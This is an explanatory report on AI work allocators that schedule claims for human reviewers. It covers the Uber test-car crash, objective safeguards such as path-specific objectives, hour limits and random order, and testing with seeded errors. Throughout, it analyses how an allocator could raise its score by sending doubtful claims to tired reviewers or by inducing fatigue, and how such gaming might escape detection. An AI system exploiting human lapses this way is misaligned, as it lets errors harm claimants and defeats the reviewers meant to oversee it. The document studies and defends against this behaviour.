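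Amazon has also tried to use allocation to protect people. In his letter to shareholders in April 2021, Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, described automated schedules that would rotate employees among jobs using different muscles and tendons, to reduce strain from repetition. Elderwand's estimate suggests how this could work. A worker making 240 movements an hour would reach 1,940 after about eight hours, so the schedule could give her a different job for the last two. That job would have to spare her lower back, and rotation would do little good if every job ran too fast. Bezos's letter announced the programme but gave no results.

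Days after the committee's report, the US Department of Labor announced a settlement in which Amazon agreed to take company-wide measures against strain injuries and pay a $145,000 penalty. Some states now regulate warehouse quotas directly (see "Legal duties on those who allocate work by AI").

### One operator in a test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's only operator was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system failed, but she had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

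The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at that point, to prevent violent braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to act. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it would not interfere with the test system. The design therefore left the operator to handle the hardest emergencies with almost no warning.

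She was badly placed to do so. The car had been out for about 45 minutes, and she had driven the same route many times, nearly always without incident. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and another to monitor the system and record events. It then gave both jobs to one operator. Parasuraman and colleagues had produced complacency in the laboratory 25 years earlier under the same two conditions, a constant, mostly reliable machine and a second task.

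The NTSB concluded that the operator's prolonged distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It gave her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause, and found that Uber contributed by inadequately assessing safety risks, supervising operators ineffectively, and not taking adequate measures against complacency. Uber prohibited operators from using phones and recorded them on camera, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings.

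Uber did not rely on this lapse. With the second person removed, the same payroll could cover up to twice as many miles, but Uber would have made that saving with a perfectly attentive operator too. It also had good reason to want an attentive operator, because a fatal crash could end the programme. The lapse was foreseeable, but whether Uber tolerated it depends on how much its managers knew. They could have found out that operators were using phones, but they rarely checked, which is closer to neglect than to a decision to accept the risk. The car used machine learning to recognise objects, but managers decided how many people should watch it, and the braking delay was a fixed rule.

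A county prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. This resembles what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, although the NTSB was unusually clear about Uber's part, and the operator broke a rule she knew.

After the crash, Uber went back to two operators, let the car brake in more emergencies and began monitoring operators in real time. Live monitoring would probably have caught an operator watching a phone, but it would help less with one who kept her eyes on the road but had stopped expecting anything to happen.

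## Writing safeguards into the allocation objective

Managers can overrule a bad schedule, but an allocator that keeps adjusting itself may return to that schedule unless the builder changes its objective or limits what the allocator controls. The table applies the five main ways of making these changes to the invented insurer's 100 decisions.

| Safeguard | Score with rested reviewer | Score with tired reviewer |
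|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 96 |
| Charge for every missed error | 64 | 16 |
| Score every plan as if she were rested | 84 | 84 |
| Limit her hours, pace or consecutive reviews | 84 | Unavailable, if the limit is tight enough |
| Take order and timing out of the allocator's control | 90 on average | 90 on average |
| Reward the skill she keeps (half the total weight) | 42 + half her test score | 48 + half her test score |

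### Charging for missed errors

The most direct correction subtracts the harm that missed errors do:

score = approvals − 3 × rejections − 20 × estimated missed errors

This favours the rested schedule only if the estimate includes more than a fifth of the missed errors, the threshold in the original example.

Suppose a second person re-examines a random tenth of the approved claims. If the insurer's allocation objective penalises only the errors she finds, it will miss at least nine tenths of all the errors on average. The insurer can correct for this by multiplying the penalty for each error found by ten, since each stands for about ten among all the approved claims. The total penalty will then be right on average if she recognises every error in her sample. If she recognises only 15 per cent of them, the total will still be too low, however many claims she examines. She will probably recognise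 more if she can't see the AI system's proposal or her colleague's approval, because she then has nothing to defer to.

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong on a given day. When the tired reviewer misses four errors, a one-in-ten sample has about a two-in-three chance of containing none of them, in which case the allocator's score is 96. The insurer would need roughly 6,000 decisions under each schedule, or about 40 working days for one reviewer, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting from these scores that the tired schedule is worse.

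The insurer also has to find a fifth of the missed errors in each kind of claim the allocator can distinguish. If it finds half of those in car-repair claims but only a tenth in medical claims, the overall share may look safe, but the allocator will still score higher by saving doubtful medical claims for late afternoon. "Testing an allocator before and after release" covers ways to estimate missed errors.

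### Scoring every plan as if the reviewer were rested

An insurer that can't find enough missed errors can instead stop rewarding schedules that tire the reviewer. It uses records of her rested work to predict how many proposals she would reject if she stayed fresh all day, and scores each schedule on that prediction. Both schedules then score 84, because a rested reviewer would approve 96 proposals and reject four.

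*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) provides the theory. It calls part of a system's surroundings "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. The main example is the preferences of people who use a recommendation system. Fatigue roughly fits the definition, since less of it is plainly better but nobody knows how heavily a reward should penalize it.

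Their method starts with a diagram of what affects what. For the insurer, it would include two paths:

- schedule → time lost between claims → score
- schedule → fatigue → approvals → score

An allocator can have an incentive to control fatigue only if its decisions affect its score through fatigue. A path-specific objective calculates the score as if those decisions had no effect on fatigue, but still counts their other effects.

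Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent values each action as if the person stayed on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way.

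That last behaviour would be a loophole in an allocator. The calculation needs a default level of fatigue, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose a default:

- the state that would result from a trusted policy, such as the insurer's old timetable
- the state that would result from a rule about how things normally change, such as a standard fatigue curve
- the starting state, held fixed

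Under the old timetable or the standard curve, the allocator can't raise its score by making the reviewer more tired. It can still raise its score by saving doubtful claims for 5 p.m., because the calculation assumes she is tired then. Holding her state fixed in the calculation removes this gain. The fixed value should describe a rested person rather than her actual state on arrival. Otherwise, the allocator scores higher by sending doubtful claims to her when she arrives exhausted than by sending them to a rested colleague.

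Both schedules score 84, so the method gives the allocator no reason to schedule difficult reviews early, and a trivial saving elsewhere could determine which schedule it picks. The scores also depend on a model. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify such effects beyond a single step without further assumptions, so a model fitted to easy morning claims would give wrong scores all day.

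Finally, a system can still cause side effects after its incentive to cause them is removed. In a simulated recommendation system, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Similarly, an allocator that hands out 150 claims a day will tire people whether or not it gains from their fatigue.

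The insurer can fix the first weakness by combining this method with a charge for missed errors. It predicts approvals and rejections for a rested reviewer but counts missed errors as they really occur. If q is again the share of missed errors that it finds in time, the scores are:

- rested: 84 − 20q
- tired: 84 − 80q

The rested schedule now scores higher whenever q, the share of missed errors the insurer finds, is above zero. The one-fifth threshold disappears because the tired schedule no longer starts 12 points ahead. If the insurer finds only 5 per cent of missed errors, the rested schedule leads by just 3 points per 100 decisions, and random variation could hide that lead for months. The combined score also does not count fewer false alarms from a tired reviewer as a benefit, though they can be one.

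Chinese food-delivery apps have made a comparable change to discourage riders from running red lights. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) describes a system, first launched in parts of Suzhou in late July 2026, that records how long a rider waits at red lights and adds that time to the delivery deadline. A rider who runs a light gets no extra time, so running it no longer helps with the deadline. The Chinese news report *美团推进算法治理优化* (云飞, 2026) describes an earlier version at Meituan, one of the largest delivery companies, that added time based on the average wait at each junction. That version eased the pressure, but a rider who ran the light still kept the extra time.

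Under either version, riders who run red lights can still finish sooner and take more orders. Xinhua quotes a rider who says he no longer needs to run them, but gives no accident figures.

### Limiting hours, pace and consecutive reviews

A hard limit leaves the score alone and restricts which plans the allocator may choose:

maximise the score, subject to hours ≤ H, claims per hour ≤ P and consecutive reviews ≤ C

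If the limits rule out the schedule that tires the reviewer, the allocator's best available score falls from 96 to 84. The insurer doesn't need to estimate missed errors, and an inspector can use ordinary logs to check that the limits were followed. But the allocator still scores higher when the reviewer is tired, so it will tire her as much as the limits allow. If she tires after five hours and the limit is six, the allocator will tend to send her doubtful claims in the sixth hour.

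Medical laboratories in the United States already work under such limits. According to *Informatics applied to cytology*, technicians who examine Pap smears for signs of cervical cancer may screen at most 100 slides in eight hours and at most 12.5 an hour. The hourly limit prevents a laboratory from assigning all 100 in one morning. Higher counts are generally acceptable when a computer has already screened the slides, because the technician examines a smaller area of each one. An insurer might use the same argument to raise its limits after introducing an AI system, but it should first check that reviewers still find the errors the system doesn't mark.

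Experimental evidence supports limiting the pace of work. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found that people under high time pressure were less accurate at finding targets in X-ray images of bags. When there was no target, they searched less of the image before deciding. They didn't rely more on the automated aid, so a company that monitored only deference would have missed the problem.

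A limit on consecutive reviews is harder to justify. A limit of 30 cases would have stopped the mammogram readers in the CO-OPS trial while their false alarms were still falling. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the readers' motivation to reduce illness, which not every reviewer shares, may have helped.

The way a company counts hours can also weaken a limit. 云飞 reports that Meituan reminds riders to rest after eight hours and forces them offline after 12, but counts only the time when they have an order. So a rider who spends two hours waiting for orders could be out for 14 hours before the app stops her.

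### Taking order and timing out of the allocator's control

The insurer could let the allocator decide which claims need a person, but send those claims to the reviewer in random order. If she is rested for half the decisions and tired for the other half, the average score is 90 whatever the allocator does, so it gains nothing by predicting when she will tire.

Random order averages 40 after subtracting the harm from all missed errors. This is better than the 16 from a schedule that exploits her tiredness, but worse than the 64 from one that protects her, because random order prevents deliberate protection as well as exploitation.

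Shuffling also produces better data on how a reviewer's catch rate changes during the day. Each kind of claim appears about equally often at every hour, so a drop after 3 p.m. can't be due to harder files arriving at 2 p.m. An insurer could shuffle only part of the queue to get this data and let the allocator arrange the rest.

Keeping the amount of work constant may also help, because changes in load can themselves cause stress and fatigue, as Kaza and colleagues point out. But finding the right number of cases requires data on how people perform at many loads.

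Random order doesn't stop an allocator from choosing who reviews each claim. If one reviewer approves doubtful claims more readily than her colleagues at any hour, the allocator can still send all of those claims to her. To prevent this, the insurer would also have to choose at random among qualified reviewers, and would lose the benefit of matching difficult claims with the people who handle them best. Urgent claims would need a separate queue.

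### Rewarding the skill a person keeps

A reviewer usually recovers from a tiring day overnight, but after a year of approving an AI system's proposals she may be worse at judging claims herself. In Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the objective includes a reward for learning:

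r = (1 − λ) · p + λ · d

Here p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, d is 1 if she later answers a question on the same topic correctly without help, and λ sets how much the later answer counts.

Buçinca and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide which kind of AI help to give people and when. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as a cook who wanted to become more flexible. On each question, the system could give them an AI recommendation with a reason, the reason alone, a button that revealed both, or no help. The researchers trained the policies on data from 142 people who received these kinds of help largely at random, then tested them on 316 new people and, in a second experiment, on 964.

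In both experiments, people using policies that rewarded accuracy were right more often than people who always saw a recommendation and a reason. One group using these policies was right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the AI alone. But the policies took into account whether the AI's recommendation was wrong, which an insurer would not know, and often withheld wrong recommendations.

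Policies that rewarded learning had much less effect. In the first experiment, people with little taste for effortful thinking learned more under the learning policy than under the accuracy policy, but the second experiment did not reproduce this result. In both experiments, people's learning under the learning policy was not significantly greater than when they always saw a recommendation and a reason. A policy with λ at 0.5 did not differ significantly from each single-purpose policy on that policy's own goal, so giving weight to learning at least did not measurably reduce accuracy.

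Better learning also did not always come with more independent checking. In the second experiment, people who did not much enjoy effortful thinking learned more when they saw only the AI's reasons, but they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. Sessions lasted about 14 minutes, which is too short to show whether a skill lasts through years of work with an AI system.

Suppose the insurer gives its reviewer a monthly test without AI help, scored out of 100, and sets λ at 0.5. The allocator then chooses the rested schedule only if it raises her test score by more than 12 points. If being tired today has no effect on next month's test, the allocator still gains from her lapses. A reward for skill is therefore a poor remedy for fatigue and is better suited to preventing the slow loss of expertise. Managers who look only at the main score may be tempted to remove the skill reward,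 as with the trust-seeking reward that Guo and colleagues tried.

### HAAS and the effect of strict rules

Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues (2026), in *HAAS*, combine hard rules with a reward for well-being. Their simulated system shares each task between one person and one AI system in one of five ways:

- Human-Only: the person works alone.
- Copilot: the person leads and the AI assists.
- Peer: they share the work about equally.
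- Supervised: the AI leads and the person approves the result.
- Autonomous: the AI works alone.

Rules apply first, and may require one of these arrangements or forbid some of them. A learning method called a contextual bandit then picks from whatever remains, and learns to favour the arrangements that produced the highest reward on similar tasks. The reward weights quality at 0.30, time at 0.20, cost at 0.10 and well-being at 0.40. Because the rules limit the options before the bandit chooses, it can't break a rule to get a higher reward.

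Pelechano and colleagues compared five levels of rules, from none to very strong. The strong level requires supervision of high-impact tasks such as quality inspection, while the very strong level also reserves some tasks for people.

| Simulated work | Rules | Cost per batch or feature | Fatigue (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | None | €147.13 | 0.926 |
| Factory | Strong | €139.07 | 0.842 |
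| Factory | Very strong | €144.65 | 0.886 |
| Software | None | €161.48 | 0.734 |
| Software | Strong | €199.05 | 0.757 |
| Software | Very strong | €243.77 | 0.956 |

In the factory, strong rules lowered both cost and fatigue. They cut the AI's unsupervised work from 40 to 3 per cent of tasks, but also cut the tasks that the person did alone, led or shared equally from about 42 to 14 per cent. Nearly all the other tasks became supervised AI work, which is less tiring in the model.

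In software development, the strictest rules required the person to analyse requirements and design the architecture without help. The person's share of the work rose from 23 to 41 per cent, and their fatigue ended up close to the maximum. Rules meant to preserve human control can therefore cause exhaustion.

More rules did not consistently help or hurt, as no rules and strong rules each gave the lowest cost in four of the eight scenarios. When the simulation ran twice as long, moderate rules led to lower cost and less fatigue than no rules in both kinds of work, perhaps because the learner had time to adapt to them. The AI working alone cost even less in every scenario, so the factory saving applies only to a company that wants people involved. Pelechano and colleagues chose the fatigue settings to be plausible and did not fit them to real workers.

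One rule they describe makes the AI take over completely when fatigue passes 0.90. They present it as an exception for a person who can no longer work safely, and they did not test it. The rule would relieve the person, but its effect depends on the kind of work the AI takes over. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a robot that gradually takes on more of a physical task as a worker's muscles tire, doing the lifting she would have done. A reviewer's job is to check the AI system, so if the system takes over her job, nobody checks it.

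In the example of 100 decisions, a complete handover means 100 approvals. That scores 100, higher than either reviewer's score, even though all five errors get through. Subtracting the harm from those errors reduces the score to zero.

The rule could also reward the allocator for exhausting someone. If supervision is expensive and extreme fatigue ends it, an allocator that plans ahead could gain by pushing her fatigue past 0.90. The learner in HAAS considers only the immediate reward, so it would not plan this, but someone who tuned its settings over many weeks might produce the same effect. The exception would not necessarily be rare, since average fatigue in the simulated factory was above 0.90 without any rules. A safer rule would pass the review to a rested colleague or make the claim wait.

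HAAS cannot show whether rules prevent an allocator from exploiting lapses, because fatigue has no stated direct effect on the quality of work. The published formula calculates quality from the task's features and some random variation, so a person with a fatigue level of 0.95 would check a file as well as she did when fresh. However, removing fatigue from the simulation raised average quality in software from 0.456 to 0.512, possibly because the learner then chose different arrangements, or because the program contains a link between fatigue and quality that is missing from the published description. A builder using HAAS to study lapses should first add a rate of catching errors that falls as fatigue rises.

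### Using the same data for protection and profit

An allocator needs some estimate of when a reviewer is tired to steer doubtful claims away from her, and it can use the same estimate to steer them towards her. Both a protective allocator and an exploitative one therefore have an incentive to observe fatigue, a term from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019). If the score rises after the insurer adds fatigue data, the insurer can't tell from that rise which kind it has built.

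The example gives a rough idea of when the data are worth using. After subtracting harm, random order averages 40. Fatigue data raise this to 64 if the allocation objective is right and lower it to 16 if the objective is wrong. If p is the insurer's confidence that the objective is right, the data help on average when:

64p + 16(1 − p) > 40, so p > 1/2

A larger share of tired hours would lower that threshold, because random order would then do worse.

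Withholding fatigue data from the allocator can also harm workers. In a simulation in *Sustainable Multi-Agent Crowdsourcing via Physics-Informed Bandits* (2026), two allocation methods that ignored fatigue kept choosing contractors with good reputations who were already tired. Each method caused between 23 and 29 burnouts in 200 rounds. Withholding the data may not prevent exploitation either, because the allocator can still learn from the approval log when the insurer's reviewer is most likely to approve doubtful claims. The insurer would then have no fatigue data to use in protecting her.

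One compromise is to use fatigue data only to enforce limits. A separate program reads the fatigue estimate and sends the allocator only whether the reviewer is available. The allocator then can't trade a little more fatigue for a few more approvals, and fewer people need access to the data. But this protects her only at the limit. It doesn't move difficult claims to the morning, and the allocator may learn that she is probably tired shortly before she usually becomes unavailable. Assigning claims in random order within her shift would stop it from using that pattern.

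Including fatigue in the score allows finer adjustments, but rewarding well-being may not reduce fatigue. In HAAS's simulated factory without rules, a learner rewarded only for low cost and speed left the person less fatigued (0.850) than one rewarded partly for well-being (0.926). This is probably because the well-being measure also penalises loss of skill and exclusion from interesting tasks, which favours giving people more work. Limits should therefore be the default use of fatigue data. If the data also enter the score, they should affect only the penalty for missed errors, so that a tired reviewer's extra approvals do not raise it.

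### Choosing a combination

The right combination depends mainly on how many missed errors the insurer can find.

| What the insurer can measure | Safeguards to combine |
|---|---|
| Only hours and number of claims | Limits on hours and pace, with random order |
| Also how often rested reviewers reject each kind of claim | The same limits, with every plan scored as if the reviewer were rested and a charge for any missed errors found |
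| Also well over a fifth of missed errors in every kind of claim, before it calculates the score | A charge for missed errors and a limit on hours, with the allocator free to set the order |
| Also how well reviewers judge claims without AI | A small reward for skill, added to the safeguards above |

Every combination of safeguards should include a limit on hours, because even a perfect measure of errors leaves out harm to the reviewer, such as a dangerous drive home.

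The obvious objection to these safeguards is their cost. In the example, the rested schedule leaves the insurer 48 points better off once the harm is counted. If the insurer re-examines ten of every 100 claims to achieve this, the checks pay for themselves as long as each costs less than 4.8 points, nearly five times the value of an approval. This assumes that the insurer bears the harm. If claimants bear it, the safeguards are a net expense for the insurer, which may need a legal reason to accept them. Strict rules can also be very expensive, as the simulated software work shows, so a company should compare several levels of strictness before choosing one.

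Limits can also cost workers money. A reviewer who earns a fixed amount per claim loses a fifth of her pay if a new limit cuts her from 150 claims a day to 120. CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) reports that China has proposed rules on pay and rest for gig workers, but that analysts expect financial pressures to limit their effect. A worker who needs the money may switch to another app when the first one forces her offline. The insurer could restore the reviewer's pay by raising the rate per claim by a quarter, or it could pay her by the hour. Cutting unpaid waiting would help too. 云飞 reports that in a Meituan trial, riders' waiting time at participating restaurants fell by 18 per cent per order compared with a year earlier.

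The objection about false precision is harder to answer. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* finds that studies of how long people can work without a break often contradict each other, possibly because they examine different kinds of work. It also cites research in which fatigue and incident risk followed different trends across work schedules. A limit of 12.5 claims an hour would therefore imply more precision than the research supports.

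If an insurer sets no limit, its allocator may increase the pace of work until approvals stop rising. The insurer could start with a cautious limit, vary it slightly at random between teams, and adjust it according to how many errors each team misses. The evidence supports limiting very long shifts more strongly than requiring a break after a set number of claims. Within a shift, reviewers could choose their own breaks, as long as breaks don't reduce their pay.

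## Testing an allocator before and after release

The insurer can adjust its limits according to missed errors only if it can count them. It should also find out whether its allocator gains from lapses before any claimant depends on the result. A full test has six steps, three of them before release:

1. Run the replacement test in simulation, with rested, tired and fully deferential reviewers.
2. Remove the fatigue data and compare how many claims close and how many errors get through.
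3. Check whether doubtful claims collect where reviewers are weakest.
4. After release, measure the catch rate with seeded errors.
5. Have a rested second reader recheck a random sample of approved claims.
6. Plot the catch rate against session length and position in the queue.

### Three simulated reviewers

An insurer can't swap its staff for people who never lapse, but a simulation can. The fully deferential reviewer, who approves everything, is especially useful because the builder doesn't need a fatigue curve to simulate her. In the example of 100 decisions with five errors, the scores are:

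| Simulated reviewer | Errors missed | No charge for missed errors | A fifth of them charged | All of them charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 1 | 84 | 80 | 64 |
| Tired | 4 | 96 | 80 | 16 |
| Fully deferential | 5 | 100 | 80 | 0 |

The allocator fails the test if its score rises as the reviewer gets worse, which happens when there is no penalty for missed errors. Penalizing a fifth of missed errors, the threshold found earlier, only makes the three scores equal.

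The simulation contains the right answer to every claim, but the builder should score the allocator only on errors that the insurer would trace in time. The builder should also count all missed errors and keep that count from the allocator. An allocator scored against the right answers could pass in simulation and still exploit human lapses at work.

The builder should then retrain the allocator against each simulated reviewer to see whether it learns to cause lapses, for example by lengthening sessions or shortening the gaps between claims. The scores above show only whether the allocator benefits from lapses.

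### Removing the fatigue data

Next, the builder trains a second allocator on the same claims without fatigue data. The comparison has four possible results:

| Claims closed without the data | Errors missed without the data | Likely use of the data |
|---|---|---|
| More | More | Protecting reviewers, at some cost in speed |
| Fewer | Fewer | Gaining speed by letting errors through |
| Fewer | More | Improving both speed and checking |
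| More | Fewer | Harming both, perhaps because the fatigue estimate is wrong |

If immediate approvals and missed errors move in opposite directions, speed and careful checking don't conflict. If they rise or fall together, the allocator was trading speed against careful checking. Suppose random order gives 97.5 immediate approvals and 2.5 missed errors per 100 decisions. A protective allocator with fatigue data gives 96 and 1, while an exploitative one gives 99 and 4.

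The builder should count errors per 100 claims, because an allocator that gets more claims processed will let more errors through in total even if everyone checks as carefully as before. If removing the fatigue data changes nothing, the allocator may be inferring fatigue from the time of day, the number of claims since login or the latest approvals. Another run without those inputs would test this.

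### Where the doubtful claims go

Before release, the insurer can also run the new allocator alongside the old one, recording its schedules without using them. Suppose that seeded errors under the old system show a catch rate of 80 per cent in the first half of the day and 60 per cent in the second. The expected catch rate for doubtful claims is then:

share in first half × 80 + share in second half × 60

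If a reviewer catches 80 per cent of doubtful claims in the first half of a session and 60 per cent in the second, random order puts half of the doubtful claims in each half and gives an overall catch rate of 70 per cent. An allocator that puts 70 per cent of the doubtful claims in the second half lowers the rate to 66 per cent, and one that puts 30 per cent there raises it to 74 per cent. The same calculation works for reviewers with different catch rates.

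A low figure can have causes other than the allocator. If documents for difficult claims arrive at noon, doubtful claims will come late under any allocator. The insurer should compare the schedule with a random order of the claims that were waiting at each moment. If the random order also gives 66 per cent, the allocator didn't cause the clustering. If it gives 70, the allocator did, and the replacement test will show whether the clustering raised the allocator's score.

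### Threat image projection

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. Threat image projection (TIP) adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of usually 1 to 4 per cent of real passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

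*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 1.2 million projections and 728 screeners. It compared the records with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who were one standard deviation better at finding projected items had almost 50 per cent higher odds of finding a real one. But screeners found 79 per cent of the real items, a lower share than of the projected ones. Threat image projection can therefore show which screeners detect more and whether detection is changing, but it overstates how many real threats screeners would stop.

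One reason is that projections can look artificial. Screeners rated a sample of them for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), and according to Buser and colleagues about a third looked unrealistic. Screeners may also remember images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its library every year, but the share of projected threats that screeners found still rose over the four years, and the data couldn't separate improved skill from memory of the images. TIP of this kind also adds only threats, so it can't measure false alarms.

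The insurer can avoid some of these problems by making seeded errors from real past mistakes, with names and dates changed, and retiring any that nearly everyone catches. It should also seed some proposals known to be correct, to measure how often reviewers wrongly flag them. A separate program should insert the seeds at random times after the allocator has arranged the queue, because otherwise the allocator would decide when to test the reviewer. The insurer must keep seeds out of the allocator's score and training data, and cancel each one as soon as the reviewer decides, so that no claimant is affected.

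A missed seed doesn't show why she missed it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study, some participants who missed defects ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect, and others saw the evidence but misread it. Asking her a short question after a missed seed could help the insurer choose between more time, better tools and training.

### The prevalence effect

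People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, but were not reliably worse at telling targets from other items. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average effect may be too high.

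Seeding makes errors more frequent, which can raise the catch rate it is supposed to measure. If 2 per cent of the AI system's proposals are wrong and the insurer seeds another 3 per cent, the reviewer faces about two and a half times as many errors.

The increase may apply only to errors that resemble the seeds. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare T or O among similar shapes, then added extra trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, four-fifths of the extra targets were of one type. Students' detection of that type in the ordinary trials rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent. Detection of the other type rose from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent, too small a change to distinguish from chance. In another experiment, a target that never appeared in the extra trials got no benefit. An insurer that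 seeds only forged medical bills could therefore measure a high catch rate while its reviewers keep missing wrongly refused claims.

More detections don't always mean better judgement. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, raised the share of images containing a target from 4 to 44 per cent in a laboratory simulation of breast screening. Participants found more targets but also tended to raise more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with a target from those without.

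The insurer can estimate the inflation by leaving some teams without seeds and having second readers count missed errors in both groups. It should keep the seeding rate constant, since a catch rate measured during a one-month trial may fall once the seeds stop. Comparisons between morning and afternoon are more reliable than the overall catch rate, because the same seeding rate affects both periods.

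Caruso and colleagues found a larger prevalence effect when people got feedback after every case, probably because it kept confirming that targets were rare. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback on seeds, especially missed ones. The insurer can take both into account by revealing each seed immediately after the decision without confirming every correct approval.

### How many seeded errors are enough

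To compare two catch rates, p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the number of seeds needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If 3 per cent of a reviewer's 150 daily claims are seeds, the reviewer sees about 4.5 seeds a day.

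| Fall in catch rate | Seeds in each group | Working days, one reviewer | Working days, 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% to 5%, as among Anthropic's testers | 106 | 47 | 3 |
| 80% to 70% | 294 | 131 | 7 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,094 | 486 | 25 |

A small test that finds no difference gives little reassurance. With 30 seeds in each group, the insurer would have only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 70 per cent.

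The formula treats every seed as independent, but reviewers differ. The insurer should compare each reviewer's late results with her own early ones, because otherwise a few strong reviewers who work long sessions could hide a decline. It should also fix the end date in advance, since checking every day and stopping at the first significant result raises the false alarm rate far above 5 per cent.

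### Rechecking approvals and plotting the catch rate

Seeds test only for the kinds of error the insurer thought of. A rested second reader should therefore also recheck real approvals, without seeing the AI system's proposal or the first decision. Suppose a team stops 900 wrong proposals in a month, and the second reader finds 20 more in a random tenth of the proposals it approved. That implies 200 missed errors and a catch rate of 82 per cent. If she also finds only two-thirds of the seeds planted among her own cases, a better estimate is 300 missed errors and a catch rate of 75 per cent. Even that rate may be too high, because errors that one reader misses are often hard for the next to spot. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first.

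*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording what kind of human review each output received, how much AI helped with the review, how serious any defect was and how long it took to discover. The insurer could use the discovery times to see what share of missed errors comes to light before it scores the allocator. The sample should include refusals as well as payments, because a wrong refusal leaves no other trace if the claimant doesn't appeal. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that sampling happens after the decision, when the harm may already have occurred. Sampling therefore can't replace a careful check of high-stakes claims before the decision.

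The last step is to combine the results in a plot, but the plot is easy to misread. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial mentioned earlier, in which the detection rate of 22 airport screeners fell over time only when bags came quickly. The screeners could work for up to an hour at a time instead of the usual 20 minutes. Only about 15 per cent of images came at the fast pace, so plotting all sessions as a single line would have hidden most of the fall. In an earlier study that the paper cites, detection at a fast pace fell from 94 to 87 per cent within 30 minutes. By contrast, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no decline over an hour of simulated screening, with or without breaks.

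Screeners in the 2023 study could also stop when they felt tired, so the later minutes probably included a larger share of people who still felt fresh. The insurer should therefore compare reviewers whose sessions lasted equally long. It should also plot separate lines for fast and slow work, then add the share of doubtful claims at each point.

| Pattern | What it suggests | Innocent cause that looks the same | How to check |
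|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful claims come when the catch rate is high | Accommodation | Difficult claims happen to arrive early | Shuffle the claims that were waiting |
| Doubtful claims come when the catch rate is low, and the allocator's score gains | Exploitation | Late documents or urgent claims | Shuffle the claims that were waiting |
| The catch rate falls, but doubtful claims are spread evenly | Lapses that the allocator isn't timing claims to use | Harder errors come late | Use seeds of equal difficulty at random times |
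| The catch rate stays flat | No decline at this pace | Tired reviewers stopped early | Compare sessions of equal length |

An allocator can exploit lapses in attention by speeding up everyone's work, without moving any doubtful claims. Randomly varying the pace between teams, as when setting the limits, would reveal this.

### Fairness to the people tested

The insurer should tell reviewers that it uses seeded errors, roughly how many, and what happens to the results, but not when one will appear. Disclosure needn't ruin the test: Chen and Howe told participants about the extra targets, because hospitals could not deceive their radiologists, and participants still responded to the higher number.

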